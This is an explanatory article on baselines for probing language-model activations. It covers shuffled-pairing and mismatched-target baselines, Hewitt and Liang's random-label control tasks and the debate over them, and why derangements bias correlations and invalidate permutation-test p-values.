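# Shuffled-pairing and mismatched-target baselines in probing studies

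## Regression probes, wrong pairings and what they are meant to show

A regression probe is a small statistical model that predicts a number from the internal state of a language model. Researchers use probes to find out what information that state contains at a given point in the computation. If a simple formula can predict the quality of an answer from the model's internal state before the answer is written, then that state contains information about quality or something correlated with it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count probes among the most widely used tools in the field.

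A probe's score means little on its own, so researchers often compare it with the score they get after deliberately pairing the internal states with the wrong numbers. A shuffled-pairing baseline reassigns the numbers among the items and fits a new probe. A mismatched-target baseline keeps the original probe and scores it against the number for another item or concept. The real score has to be clearly higher than the score from the wrong pairing.

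### From a prompt to an activation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every token, called the activation. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so, as Barez and colleagues explain, the activation at a given layer is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all layers up to that point. The model used in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) produces 29 vectors of 2,048 numbers each for a single token position.

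Many studies take the activation at the last token of the prompt. The vector at each token can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so only the last position can draw on the whole prompt, and the model has not yet written anything at that point. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* adds the practical reason that the answer's tokens would contaminate the measurement. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, "just before the answer" becomes ambiguous. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, probe both the last token of the input and the later step at which the model has written out its reasoning and is about to give its judgment.

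Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and an expert rates each answer from 1 to 5. For each question, a researcher saves the activation at the last prompt token, which the model computes before it writes the answer. The researcher wants to know whether a probe can use this activation to predict the answer's rating, which is called the target.

Two published studies come close to the example. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses a probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token to predict whether the model's first attempt at each of 444 programming tasks will pass. The probe reaches an AUC of 0.881, which means a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure about 88% of the time (guessing would give 50%). *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) studies models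 that grade summaries from 1 to 5. It tests whether the activation immediately before the model gives its grade predicts expert judgment better than the grade does. In that study the summary is already in the prompt, so the probe has to recover an assessment of it, whereas the probe in the example has to make something more like a forecast.

### Fitting the probe and scoring it

Before fitting anything, the researcher sets some items aside, say 200 of the 1,000. The other 800 are the training items. For item $i$, call the activation $x_i$ and the rating $y_i$. The probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the products up and adds a constant, so its prediction is $\hat y_i = w^\top x_i + b$. Ridge regression, the usual choice, picks the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimize

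$$\sum_{i \in \text{train}} \left(y_i - b - w^\top x_i\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The sum measures how far the predictions miss the training ratings. The last term penalizes large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary least squares. With a very large $\lambda$, the weights shrink towards zero until the probe predicts the average training rating for every item.

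The penalty matters because activations often have more dimensions than the dataset has items, as *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes for language-model probing. With 800 training ratings and 2,048 weights, least squares without the penalty can usually fit the ratings perfectly, and it could fit 800 random numbers equally well. Only the score on the 200 held-out items is therefore evidence that the activations carry information about the ratings.

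The held-out items also must not influence any choice made before scoring. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) selects $\lambda$ by cross-validation within the training set, from twenty values between 0.01 and 1,000. Gao and colleagues rescale the activations with averages and spreads computed on the training items alone. When data are scarce, researchers often divide the items into several folds and hold out each fold in turn, so that every item gets a prediction from a probe that wasn't trained on it. *Excess Separability* (2026) scores its ridge probe this way.

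The usual score is held-out $R^2$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{test}} (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_{i \in \text{test}} (y_i - \bar y_{\text{train}})^2},$$

where $\bar y_{\text{train}}$ is the average rating among the training items. A perfect probe scores 1. A probe that does no better than always guessing the training average scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

Standard software puts the average of the test items in the denominator instead, so always guessing the training average can score well below zero. *What masking geometry works best for EEG foundation models?* (2026) provides an example using brain recordings rather than text. Its ridge probe predicts a vigilance score with an $R^2$ of −0.355, but the people in the test set differ so much from those in the training set that always guessing the training average gets −0.413. The probe is therefore slightly better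 than the constant guess, and it would score about +0.04 under the definition above. Even when the training and test sets don't differ in this way, a predictor with no signal scores slightly below zero, as *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) notes.

Correlation is more forgiving than $R^2$ because it ignores any constant error. It measures how closely predictions and targets rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose five held-out answers have the ratings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the training average is 3, and the probe predicts 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The correlation is 1, but $R^2$ is −1. The fairer measure depends on the purpose. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), which also rates answers from a judge model's activations, reports correlations with reference ratings, which makes sense if the aim is to put answers in the right order.

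Some targets are vectors, for instance the activity of many points in a brain. Cosine similarity then measures how closely the predicted vector $u$ and the true vector $v$ point in the same direction:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

It too runs from −1 to 1, but unlike correlation it does not subtract averages first.

### Other ways to get a high score

Suppose the probe in the example reaches a held-out $R^2$ of 0.3. This could mean that the model represents, to some degree, how good its answer will be, but there are at least four other explanations.

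A flexible probe can score well even when the pairings are wrong. Scoring on held-out data mostly prevents this, but not if the researcher tries every layer and reports the best test score, because the best of many noisy scores will look good by luck. The baseline score therefore has to be selected in the same way. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports the average of its three best $R^2$ values over all layers and 30 components, and it selects the three best in the same way after shuffling.

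Leakage between training and test items is harder to spot. If the 1,000 questions include two phrasings of the same question, one may land in the training set and the other in the test set, and the probe can do well by recognizing the question. Yu and colleagues guard against this in their tests on who bears responsibility for a bad outcome. For their constructed stories, they hold out a whole type of scenario at a time, and they run the Chinese and English versions separately so that no probe trains on a translation of a test item.

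The score itself can also contain an offset. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have opposite second numbers, the only ones that vary, yet their cosine similarity is 0.98 because they share a large first number. If all the targets in a study share a component like that, a probe that has learned nothing about individual items will still get a high cosine similarity. This is one reason a floor can be well above zero.

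Finally, covariates are measured properties that may correlate with both the activation and the target. Expert raters may prefer long answers, for example, and Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) show in *How Much is Left?* that a linear probe at the last prompt token can predict the answer's length. Properties of the prompt can also be covariates. In the programming study, prompt length alone predicts success with an AUC of 0.657, so the probe has to beat that figure, not just 0.5. Garg (2026) makes the general point in *How High Is 0.6?* that even a respectable $R^2$ can come entirely from simple facts about the prompt that can be measured without looking inside the model.

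### Refitting the probe or keeping it

To build a shuffled-pairing baseline for the example, the researcher shuffles the ratings so that the activation for question 17 might be paired with the rating of answer 402, then fits a new probe to the wrong pairs and scores it. One shuffle may score high or low by luck, so researchers normally repeat this many times. *MVPANI*, a software toolkit for brain-imaging data, automates the procedure. It shuffles the training scores, retrains, predicts the test items, repeats these steps, and counts how often a shuffled run does at least as well as the real one.

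"We shuffled the labels" does not fully describe a baseline, because studies shuffle them in different ways. Yu and colleagues shuffle only the training labels and test against the true ones. *MVPA permutation schemes*, also from brain imaging, describes two other common practices: relabeling the whole dataset before dividing it into folds, and relabeling each fold separately.

A mismatched-target baseline uses the probe trained on the true pairs, without refitting it. The researcher has the probe predict the 200 held-out ratings and compares each prediction with the rating of a different answer. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* does essentially this when it shuffles the measured values inside each held-out set 200 times and recomputes the correlation. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) applies the same idea to a decoder that is not a regression probe. The decoder turns activations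 into a list of 50 candidate tokens, and another language model then tries to find the hidden intermediate fact in the list. In one setting, its first guess is right in 74.6% of cases. When each list is replaced with the list from another example of the same task, the figure drops to 0.6%.

A mismatched target can also come from another concept. For example, the researcher could score the probe for overall quality against politeness ratings of the same answers. If it predicts politeness as well as it predicts quality, it is not specific to quality.

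Authors use these names loosely, so a baseline's procedure is a safer guide than its name. The "random-label control" in *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) is a shuffled-pairing baseline. When the probes are retrained on shuffled labels, their accuracies fall from between 0.69 and 0.91 to an average of 0.332, about what guessing among three classes gives. Merzouk and colleagues also retrain on shuffled targets, but credit the idea to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which give the inputs new random labels. Their shuffled probes are off by 66.5 to 67.6 tokens, compared with 34.5 for the real probe and 70.2 for the best constant guess, so the floor set by shuffling differs slightly from the error of a constant guess. The "derangement-null" in *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?* (2026) is a shuffle in which no item may keep its own target. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*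 (2026) calls its wrong pairing a "random-matching control" and uses no regression. Garg uses "floor" differently, to mean the best score that a chosen set of simple inputs can reach under the correct pairing.

Two other kinds of shuffling have little to do with wrong pairings. The first scrambles the order of the words in a text to test whether word order matters, as the "shuffled baseline" does in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026). *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) lists this kind of shuffle as a word-order control, separately from a "circular shift", which misaligns two recordings in time and does create wrong pairs. The second kind reshuffles the train-test split. The programming study averages over 50 random splits, but every task keeps its own result in all of them, so the spread of ±0.008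 shows how stable the score is and does not provide a baseline.

### The null hypothesis behind each baseline

A shuffled-pairing baseline tests the hypothesis that activations and targets are independent, so that knowing the activation for a question would tell you nothing about the rating of its answer. *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017) states this hypothesis for data and class labels. If it were true, the real pairing would be no different from a random one, and the real score should look like the shuffled ones. The comparison is fair only if everything except the pairing stays the same. *Spectral and Directed Connectivity EEG Markers for Classifying Alzheimer’s Disease, Frontotemporal Dementia* therefore repeats its entire procedure, including the choice of features and settings, for each of 1,000 shuffles. To get the p-value, it counts the shuffles that match or beat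 the real score, adds one, and divides by 1,001. The smallest p-value it could report is about 0.001, however far the real score is from the shuffled ones.

A mismatched-target baseline tests a narrower null hypothesis, that a particular probe's predictions fit the items' own targets no better than they fit other items' targets. When the wrong target comes from another concept, the null hypothesis is that the probe tracks the intended concept no better than the other one.

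Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, make the same distinction for classifiers. They write that shuffling only the test data tests whether this classifier beats chance, while shuffling all the data and retraining tests whether any classifier that beats chance could be learned. They prefer retraining, though they call the difference subtle and have no formal analysis to support the preference. Retraining seems right for testing whether activations carry any information about a target. For a probe already in use, for example to flag bad answers before a user sees them, the relevant question is often whether that particular probe beats chance, and testing this takes far less computation.

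Neither null hypothesis is about quality. Suppose the experts in the example reward only length, and the activation carries information about how long the answer will be. Activation and rating are then dependent, so both hypotheses are false. The real probe will do well and the shuffled one will score close to zero, even though the real probe has picked up only how long the answers will be.

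## Random-label control tasks and the dispute over what they measure

In the mid-2010s, researchers began training probes to recover grammatical information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from the activations of language models. The probes were often very accurate, but it was hard to tell how much of that accuracy came from the language model, because a probe is also trained, and a flexible one with enough labeled examples might learn the task on its own. In 2018, Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman found that probes for parts of speech did almost as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to isolate the probe's own contribution.

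### One random tag per word

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which each word gets one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The activations come from ELMo, a 2018 language model, and the sentences come from a standard corpus that linguists tagged by hand.

To build the control task, Hewitt and Liang draw a random tag for each distinct word (or "word type") in the corpus. They draw common tags more often, so the random tags are about as frequent as the real ones. Every occurrence of a word gets the same tag, so if "dog" draws the tag for past-tense verbs, it is labeled a past-tense verb in every sentence. They then train a new probe of the same kind to predict the random tags from the same activations, and score it on held-out sentences.

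The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the language model can't have learned them. The probe has to recognize which word it is looking at and remember that word's tag. Selectivity is the gap between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are small neural networks with at least one hidden layer between input and output. These are some of their results for tagging:

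| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large MLP are practically tied on the real tags, but the MLP is more than 20 points better on the random tags, so its high accuracy on the real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training and was the most popular way to keep probes simple, didn't help. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units did help, and it barely reduced accuracy on the real tags.

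On a harder task, the probe had to find the word on which each word in a sentence depends grammatically. In the control version, each word type was randomly assigned to point always to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The MLP scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, for a selectivity of −0.7.

### Why the labels have to repeat

A control task and a shuffled-pairing baseline should give very different scores, even though they sound similar. Suppose a corpus has only two tags, noun and verb, which are equally common. The word "light" occurs ten times in the training sentences and once in a held-out sentence. For the control task, a single coin flip assigns the verb tag to all eleven occurrences. A probe that can identify "light" from the activation will tag the held-out occurrence correctly.

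If 90% of the held-out words also occur in the training sentences, a perfect memorizer gets all of those right and guesses half of the rest correctly, for an accuracy of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%. Hewitt and Liang describe this ceiling as the share of held-out words that the probe has seen in training, plus chance accuracy on the others.

If we flip a separate coin for every occurrence instead, the ten training occurrences might come out as six nouns and four verbs. The held-out occurrence gets its own flip, so recognizing the word no longer helps. A flexible probe may still fit the training tags perfectly, but no probe's expected accuracy on the held-out tags can exceed 50%.

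Shuffling the existing labels among items has nearly the same effect as assigning each item's label by a separate coin flip, which is why the shuffled probes in *Knowing Before Answering* scored close to chance on all 13 models.

A control task can assign random labels to words or to any other unit, as long as the same unit appears in both the training and test data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives one random label to each position in a chain of reasoning, because position is the shortcut its probes might exploit.

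The control loses its purpose when the test items don't appear in the training set. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, use regression probes to predict statistics such as how often one token follows another, and they keep any token sequence from appearing in both the training and test sets. The control probe has nothing useful to memorize, and its $R^2$ is negative throughout. Subtracting a negative number makes selectivity higher than the real score, and for some tasks it exceeds 1, the maximum possible $R^2$. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, omits control tasks because all its test words are new. That seems right for memorizing words, though a probe could still use other shortcuts.

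### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) made the most thorough criticism a year after the original paper, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They agree that probes need baselines but object to this one. In real language, a word like "love" can be a noun, as in "love is blind", or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag. This makes the task fairly trivial and unlike natural language. A lookup table can solve it as well as any probe by returning the tag it saw in training or, for a new word, the most common tag.

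They also ask why a probe should be penalized for memorizing. Learning a language involves a lot of memorization, and choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorizing.

Their alternative leaves the labels alone and degrades the activation. A control function $c$ turns the activation $R$ into something simpler, typically a fixed vector for the word that ignores the rest of the sentence. The "gain" is how much more the full activation reveals about the true tag $T$:

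$$\mathcal{G} = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R).$$

Here $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the tag, in bits, that remains when the activation is known. Pimentel and colleagues estimate it with the best probe they can train, however complex. For English, the initial uncertainty is 3.61 bits. Knowing the activations of BERT, another 2018 language model, reduces it to 0.23 bits, while knowing fixed word vectors reduces it to 0.39. BERT's gain over the word vectors is therefore 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty.

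BERT outperformed the fixed vectors in only five of eleven languages. In the other six, the estimated gain was slightly negative, which is impossible in theory because the activation determines the word and therefore its fixed vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data. Even so, from these results, part of speech appears to depend mostly on the word itself, and a probe's 97% accuracy in predicting it is little evidence of whether a model uses context.

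Pimentel and colleagues point out that control functions also have a problem. If every sentence produces distinct activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would then measure a fact about English and reveal nothing about BERT. They concede that a model may make the information easier to extract, but say that nobody had properly defined "easier", and they don't try to define it themselves. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes conditional probing, a 2021 follow-up by Hewitt and others that gives the probe a control variable, such as the word's identity, alongside the activation. This is close to measuring the gain over a control function.

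Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested the premise that only the probe can learn a control task. If that were true, a probe's control accuracy should be about the same whichever activations it is trained on. They ran the tagging control on GPT-2 and on a copy with all its parameters randomly reset. Control accuracy was lower with the reset copy, falling from 69.6% to 45.7% for the MLP and from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear classifier. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe.

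The same experiment produced contradictory rankings. Besides the two probes, Li and colleagues tested a method that trains a prefix for GPT-2's input so that the model predicts the tag itself. Its control accuracy on the trained model was 74.5%, which made it the least selective of the three. But the prefix method learned the least on its own when tested on the reset model, where it got only 13.1% of the real tags right, barely more than the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, while the MLP got 47.9%.

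In Hewitt and Liang's own results, control accuracy varied with the activations even when the probe stayed the same. Their linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags from ELMo's first layer, 65.2% from its second, and 75.7% on a partly untrained version of ELMo. The increase on the partly untrained version differs from the GPT-2 result, probably because that version kept its trained word vectors and randomized only the layers that mix in context, whereas Li and colleagues reset everything. Both results make sense if the control score measures how easily a given probe can tell words apart in a given set of activations.

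On that reading, negative selectivity is not necessarily a problem. Wang and colleagues find it at every stage of training when they probe for how far apart two related words are in a sentence's grammatical structure and how deeply a word is nested in it. These tasks are harder than the control because they depend heavily on context, while the control needs only the word's identity, which is easy to read from the activations. Selectivity on both tasks still rises steadily as the language model trains, so the probes are picking up something the model is learning.

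### Where selectivity helps

The best case for selectivity comes from comparing representations with the same probe. On the real tags, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 96.6% with ELMo's second layer and 96.3% with the version whose context layers were untrained, so accuracy alone suggests that training those layers made almost no difference. But control accuracy was 10 points lower with the second layer, which shows that words were much harder to identify from it. Since the probe still tagged them about equally well, it was probably relying on something other than word identity, and grammatical information from the context is the obvious candidate.

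This argument works only because the control score varies with the representation. Pimentel and colleagues reply that such differences show only that the information is more accessible in one place than in another. That is a fair description, but most users of simple probes want to measure accessibility. Even if the text already contains all the information, it is informative to find that a linear formula can extract it from an activation.

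Controls also reveal plain mistakes. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) probes models for the color of an object and counts an answer as correct if it is among the probe's ten highest-ranked guesses. There are only about eight colors, so a probe that has learned only which colors occur can fit most of them into ten guesses. On a Llama model, one of the paper's probes scored 82.4% and the control probe scored 88.2%. The control matched or beat the real probe in all six models tested, and without it the study would have reported six false positives. Any wrong pairing that keeps the same set of colors should expose this shortcut.

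### From tags to city coordinates

Selectivity subtracts accuracies, which is awkward for a regression probe whose error is in kilometers or squared millions of people. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, used a ratio instead. They took activations for the names of 3,527 cities in short sentences such as "She moved to X" and trained probes on 80% of the data to predict latitude and longitude. For the control they randomly permuted the targets, retrained the probe, repeated this ten times and averaged the errors. They then computed the probe error reduction:

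$$\text{PER} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}}.$$

A perfect probe scores 1, a probe no better than the control scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

With the large version of BERT and a Lasso probe (linear regression with an L1 penalty instead of ridge's L2), the predicted city locations were off by 3,077 km on average. With permuted targets, the average error was 6,911 km, so the real pairing gives an error reduction of 1 − 3,077/6,911 = 0.555. However, predictions that miss by about 3,000 km indicate only roughly which continent a city is on.

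Liétard and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang for this control, but they shuffle the targets among items. This doesn't give the probe a random rule that carries over to new cities, so it can't show how well the probe memorizes. It does provide a baseline, and the formula is close to the $R^2$ defined earlier, with the shuffled probe's error in place of the error from always guessing the training average.

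That substitution can give a less accurate probe a higher score. An MLP on the same BERT activations was off by 3,315 km, worse than the Lasso probe, yet its error reduction was higher, at 0.585, because its error with permuted targets was 7,997 km. A flexible probe that fits noise has an especially large error on shuffled targets, and dividing by that larger error raises its score. Error reductions are therefore safest for comparing activations under the same type of probe, and even then the raw errors should be reported.

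### How recent surveys describe the control

Criticism of probing may have reduced its use. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on what language models know about syntax. Among studies of models that, like BERT, read text in both directions, the number using probes fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023. They suggest that growing awareness of the method's limits may be one reason. One such limit, according to Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Transparent AI*, is that edge probing, which tests how models encode sentence structure, doesn't explain why certain layers specialize in certain linguistic properties.

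Barez and colleagues devote a section to control tasks and put reporting them first in a list of standards for probing research. But they describe the control as assigning random labels "to inputs", without saying that each word keeps its label, so a reader could easily build an ordinary shuffle instead. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) similarly gives each question in a visual test a random answer from A to D and calls this a control task after Hewitt and Liang. It treats above-chance accuracy on the control as a sign that the probe is too flexible. However, when each question gets a separate random letter, even a very flexible probe should get only about 25% of new questions right, and "selectivity" becomes little more than accuracy minus chance.

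The original definition is also still in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) assigns each distinct word one random part of speech and explains why the assignment has to be random and consistent. *Excess Separability*, which looks for signs that a model saw test questions during training, asks for both a random-label task and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of questions. The classifier covers shortcuts, such as differences in wording, that random labels can't reveal.

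## Derangements and arbitrary shuffles compared on a small example

Shuffling the targets can leave some items with their own target. In a random shuffle of 500 ratings, one answer on average keeps its own rating, which makes it a fixed point. Some researchers avoid this by using derangements, which are shuffles with no fixed points.

Derangements break every true pair, which is the purpose of the baseline, but they push the average score slightly below zero and can produce invalid p-values. The choice between a derangement and an arbitrary shuffle depends on whether the researcher wants a single baseline score to report or a significance test.

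### Four items

In this example, a probe predicts the ratings of four held-out answers perfectly. With the average subtracted, the predictions and targets are both −3, −1, 1 and 3. The researcher keeps the predictions in this order and rearranges the targets. The correlation is the sum of each prediction times the target next to it, divided by 20 (the sum of the squares, 9 + 1 + 1 + 9). The true order gives 20/20 = 1.

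Four targets have 24 possible orders, and nine of these are derangements:

| Targets set against −3, −1, 1, 3 | Sum of products | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −3, 3, 1 | 12 | 0.6 |
| −1, 1, 3, −3 | −4 | −0.2 |
| −1, 3, −3, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, −3, 3, −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 3, −3, −1 | −12 | −0.6 |
| 1, 3, −1, −3 | −16 | −0.8 |
| 3, −3, −1, 1 | −4 | −0.2 |
| 3, 1, −3, −1 | −16 | −0.8 |
| 3, 1, −1, −3 | −20 | −1 |

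The sums add up to −60, so the mean correlation is −60/(9 × 20) = −1/3. Individual derangements vary widely around this mean. The first has a correlation of 0.6 even though every target is wrong, because each answer swaps targets with another answer that has a similar rating.

The other 15 orders leave at least one target in place. Sorting all 24 by their number of fixed points gives a simple pattern:

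| Fixed points | Number of orders | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | −1/3 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

(Exactly three fixed points are impossible, because the only position left for the fourth target would be its own.) The mean over all 24 orders is (−3 + 0 + 2 + 1)/24 = 0. The true pairs that survive an arbitrary shuffle bring the average up to exactly zero, so they don't inflate it.

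### Why derangements average below zero

The item with target −3 can't keep that target in a derangement, so it gets −1, 1 or 3, which average +1. The mean of all four targets is 0, so items with low targets get above-mean targets on average, and items with high targets get below-mean ones.

In general, let $p_i$ and $y_i$ be the predictions and targets for $n$ items after subtracting their averages, and let $r$ be their true correlation. The targets sum to zero, so the $n-1$ targets other than $y_i$ average $-y_i/(n-1)$. In a random derangement, item $i$ is equally likely to get any of these. The expected sum of products is therefore

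$$\sum_i p_i \left(\frac{-y_i}{n-1}\right) = -\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i p_i y_i .$$

Shuffling doesn't change the number we divide by to get a correlation, so the mean correlation over all derangements is

$$-\frac{r}{n-1}.$$

In an arbitrary shuffle, item $i$ is equally likely to get any of the $n$ targets, including its own. The targets average zero, so the mean correlation over all shuffles is exactly 0, however good the probe is. By the same reasoning, the mean over shuffles with $f$ fixed points is $r(f-1)/(n-1)$, which matches the table above.

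Each item has a 1 in $n$ chance of keeping its own target, so an arbitrary shuffle has one fixed point on average, whether there are four items or four million. The chance of having at least one comes from the number of derangements, which Mendonça (2018), in *Efficient generation of random derangements with the expected distribution of cycle lengths*, gives as

$$d_n = n!\left(1 - \frac{1}{1!} + \frac{1}{2!} - \dots + \frac{(-1)^n}{n!}\right).$$

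As the number of items grows, the fraction of shuffles that are derangements quickly approaches $1/e$, or about 0.37, so about 63% of arbitrary shuffles contain at least one true pair. With four items, the figure is already 15/24, or 62.5%.

The negative average is a problem only for small datasets. The last column below shows the standard deviation of the correlation from one arbitrary shuffle, which is $1/\sqrt{n-1}$.

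| Items | Derangement mean, r = 1 | Derangement mean, r = 0.5 | Standard deviation of one shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.333 | −0.167 | 0.577 |
| 20 | −0.053 | −0.026 | 0.229 |
| 500 | −0.002 | −0.001 | 0.045 |

Even with 20 items, a single shuffle is too noisy to reveal the bias. Averaging 200 shuffles reduces the standard error to about 0.016, which is small enough to detect a mean of −0.053. A researcher who doesn't know the formula might look for a cause in the model. With 500 items, the average of 200 shuffles has a standard error of about 0.003, which is too large to detect the bias.

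Fixed points hardly matter in large datasets unless there are outliers. If one extreme item contributes half of a real correlation of 0.6, any shuffle that leaves it in place gets 0.3 from that item alone. In a dataset of 500, only one shuffle in 500 will do this, but a study that reports a single shuffle could happen to use one that does.

All of this assumes that the predictions stay the same, as they do in a mismatched-target baseline. If the researcher refits the probe after each shuffle, the predictions change and the formula no longer applies. The choice between a derangement and an arbitrary shuffle probably matters less then, because one true pair among 800 training items has almost no effect on the probe.

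### When to use a derangement

A derangement makes sense when a study reports one wrong pairing and describes it as wrong for every item. Suppose someone repeated the token-list swap in *Reading Between the Dots* on only 20 examples with an arbitrary shuffle. On average, one example would keep its own list. About three in four first guesses are correct with the right list, so this would add almost four percentage points to a baseline that should be close to zero. A derangement avoids this because every example gets another example's list.

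A permutation test is different, because it asks how unusual the real score is among the scores that shuffling can produce. If $b$ of $K$ random shuffles score at least as high as the real pairing, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{K+1}.$$

The extra 1 counts the real pairing. Many researchers leave it out and report $b/K$, which can be zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, prove that this produces too many false positives. When there is no relationship, the real score is equally likely to take any rank among the shuffled ones, so $b$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to $K$. With 20 shuffles, the rule "$b/K$ is at most 0.05" counts both $b = 0$ and $b = 1$ as significant, so its false-positive rate is 2/21, or 9.5%, instead of 5%. The error becomes serious when a study runs many tests. With 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, about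 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect, and those p-values would still be zero after any correction for multiple testing.

Phipson and Smyth also show that $(b+1)/(K+1)$ is exact when all the shuffles are different and no two of them give the same score. If the same shuffle can come up twice, as in most software, the formula gives p-values that are slightly too large.

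### Why the shuffles have to form a group

Counting the real order is necessary but not sufficient. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, prove that the false-positive rate stays at or below the chosen level if the researcher counts the real order and draws the shuffles from a group. A set of shuffles is a group if it meets three conditions:

- It includes the shuffle that leaves everything in place.
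- For every shuffle in the set, the shuffle that undoes it is also in the set.
- Doing one shuffle from the set and then another always gives a shuffle in the set.

The $K$ shuffles a researcher draws don't need to form a group themselves. Hemerik and Goeman consider Phipson and Smyth's proof incomplete because it treats random shuffles like fresh datasets drawn from the null hypothesis, and so never shows which sets of shuffles are safe to use.

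A group works because applying all of its shuffles gives the same collection of orders, whichever of those orders you start from. The real order is therefore an ordinary member of the collection. Hemerik and Goeman (2020) show in *Another Look at the Lady Tasting Tea* that, conversely, any set of shuffles with this symmetry must be a group.

Derangements fail the first condition by definition, and they also fail the third. In the four-item example, moving every target one place along is a derangement, and so is swapping the first with the second and the third with the fourth. Doing one after the other puts two targets back where they started, so adding the real order to the set doesn't make it a group.

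The example is small enough to check how using only derangements affects p-values. If the predictions are unrelated to the targets, all 24 orders are equally likely to be the real one. For each possible real order, we compute a p-value by comparing its correlation with those of ten orders: its nine derangements and itself. A valid p-value is 0.3 or lower at most 30% of the time, but this one is 0.3 or lower for 9 of the 24 orders, or 37.5%. If we leave the real order out of the comparison, the p-value is exactly zero for two of the 24.

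Some geneticists made this kind of mistake when comparing treated and untreated samples. They used only "balanced" permutations, which move exactly half of each group into the other. Like derangements, these permutations were appealing because they seem to remove the original difference most thoroughly. Southworth, Kim and Owen (2009), in *Properties of Balanced Permutations*, showed that they don't form a mathematical group and that the resulting p-values can be much too small, particularly at strict significance thresholds.

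Ramdas, Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions*, prove that any fixed set of shuffles, even one that isn't a group, gives a valid test if the researcher draws one extra shuffle from the set and undoes it before applying each of the others. Their example also has four items. The set contains the original order and two shuffles, both derangements, and the test statistic is the sum of the first two numbers. On pure noise, the ordinary p-value is 1/3 half of the time, while the corrected p-value is 1/3 only one time in six.

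The correction is useful when a restricted set of shuffles has some other advantage. *Restricted Block Permutation for Two-Sample Testing* (2025), for instance, relies on it to reduce the number of possible shuffles. But it defeats the purpose of a derangement, because undoing one random derangement and then applying another can put targets back in place. This leaves $n/(n-1)$ fixed points on average, slightly more than the average of one for an arbitrary shuffle.

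With 500 items, a p-value based on derangements would probably be close to the correct one, because the bias is small compared with the spread of the shuffled scores. But arbitrary shuffles are just as easy to draw, so I see no reason to accept even a small error.

### What 20 and 200 shuffles allow

The lowest possible p-value is $1/(K+1)$, which is 1/21, or about 0.048, for 20 shuffles and 1/201, or about 0.005, for 200.

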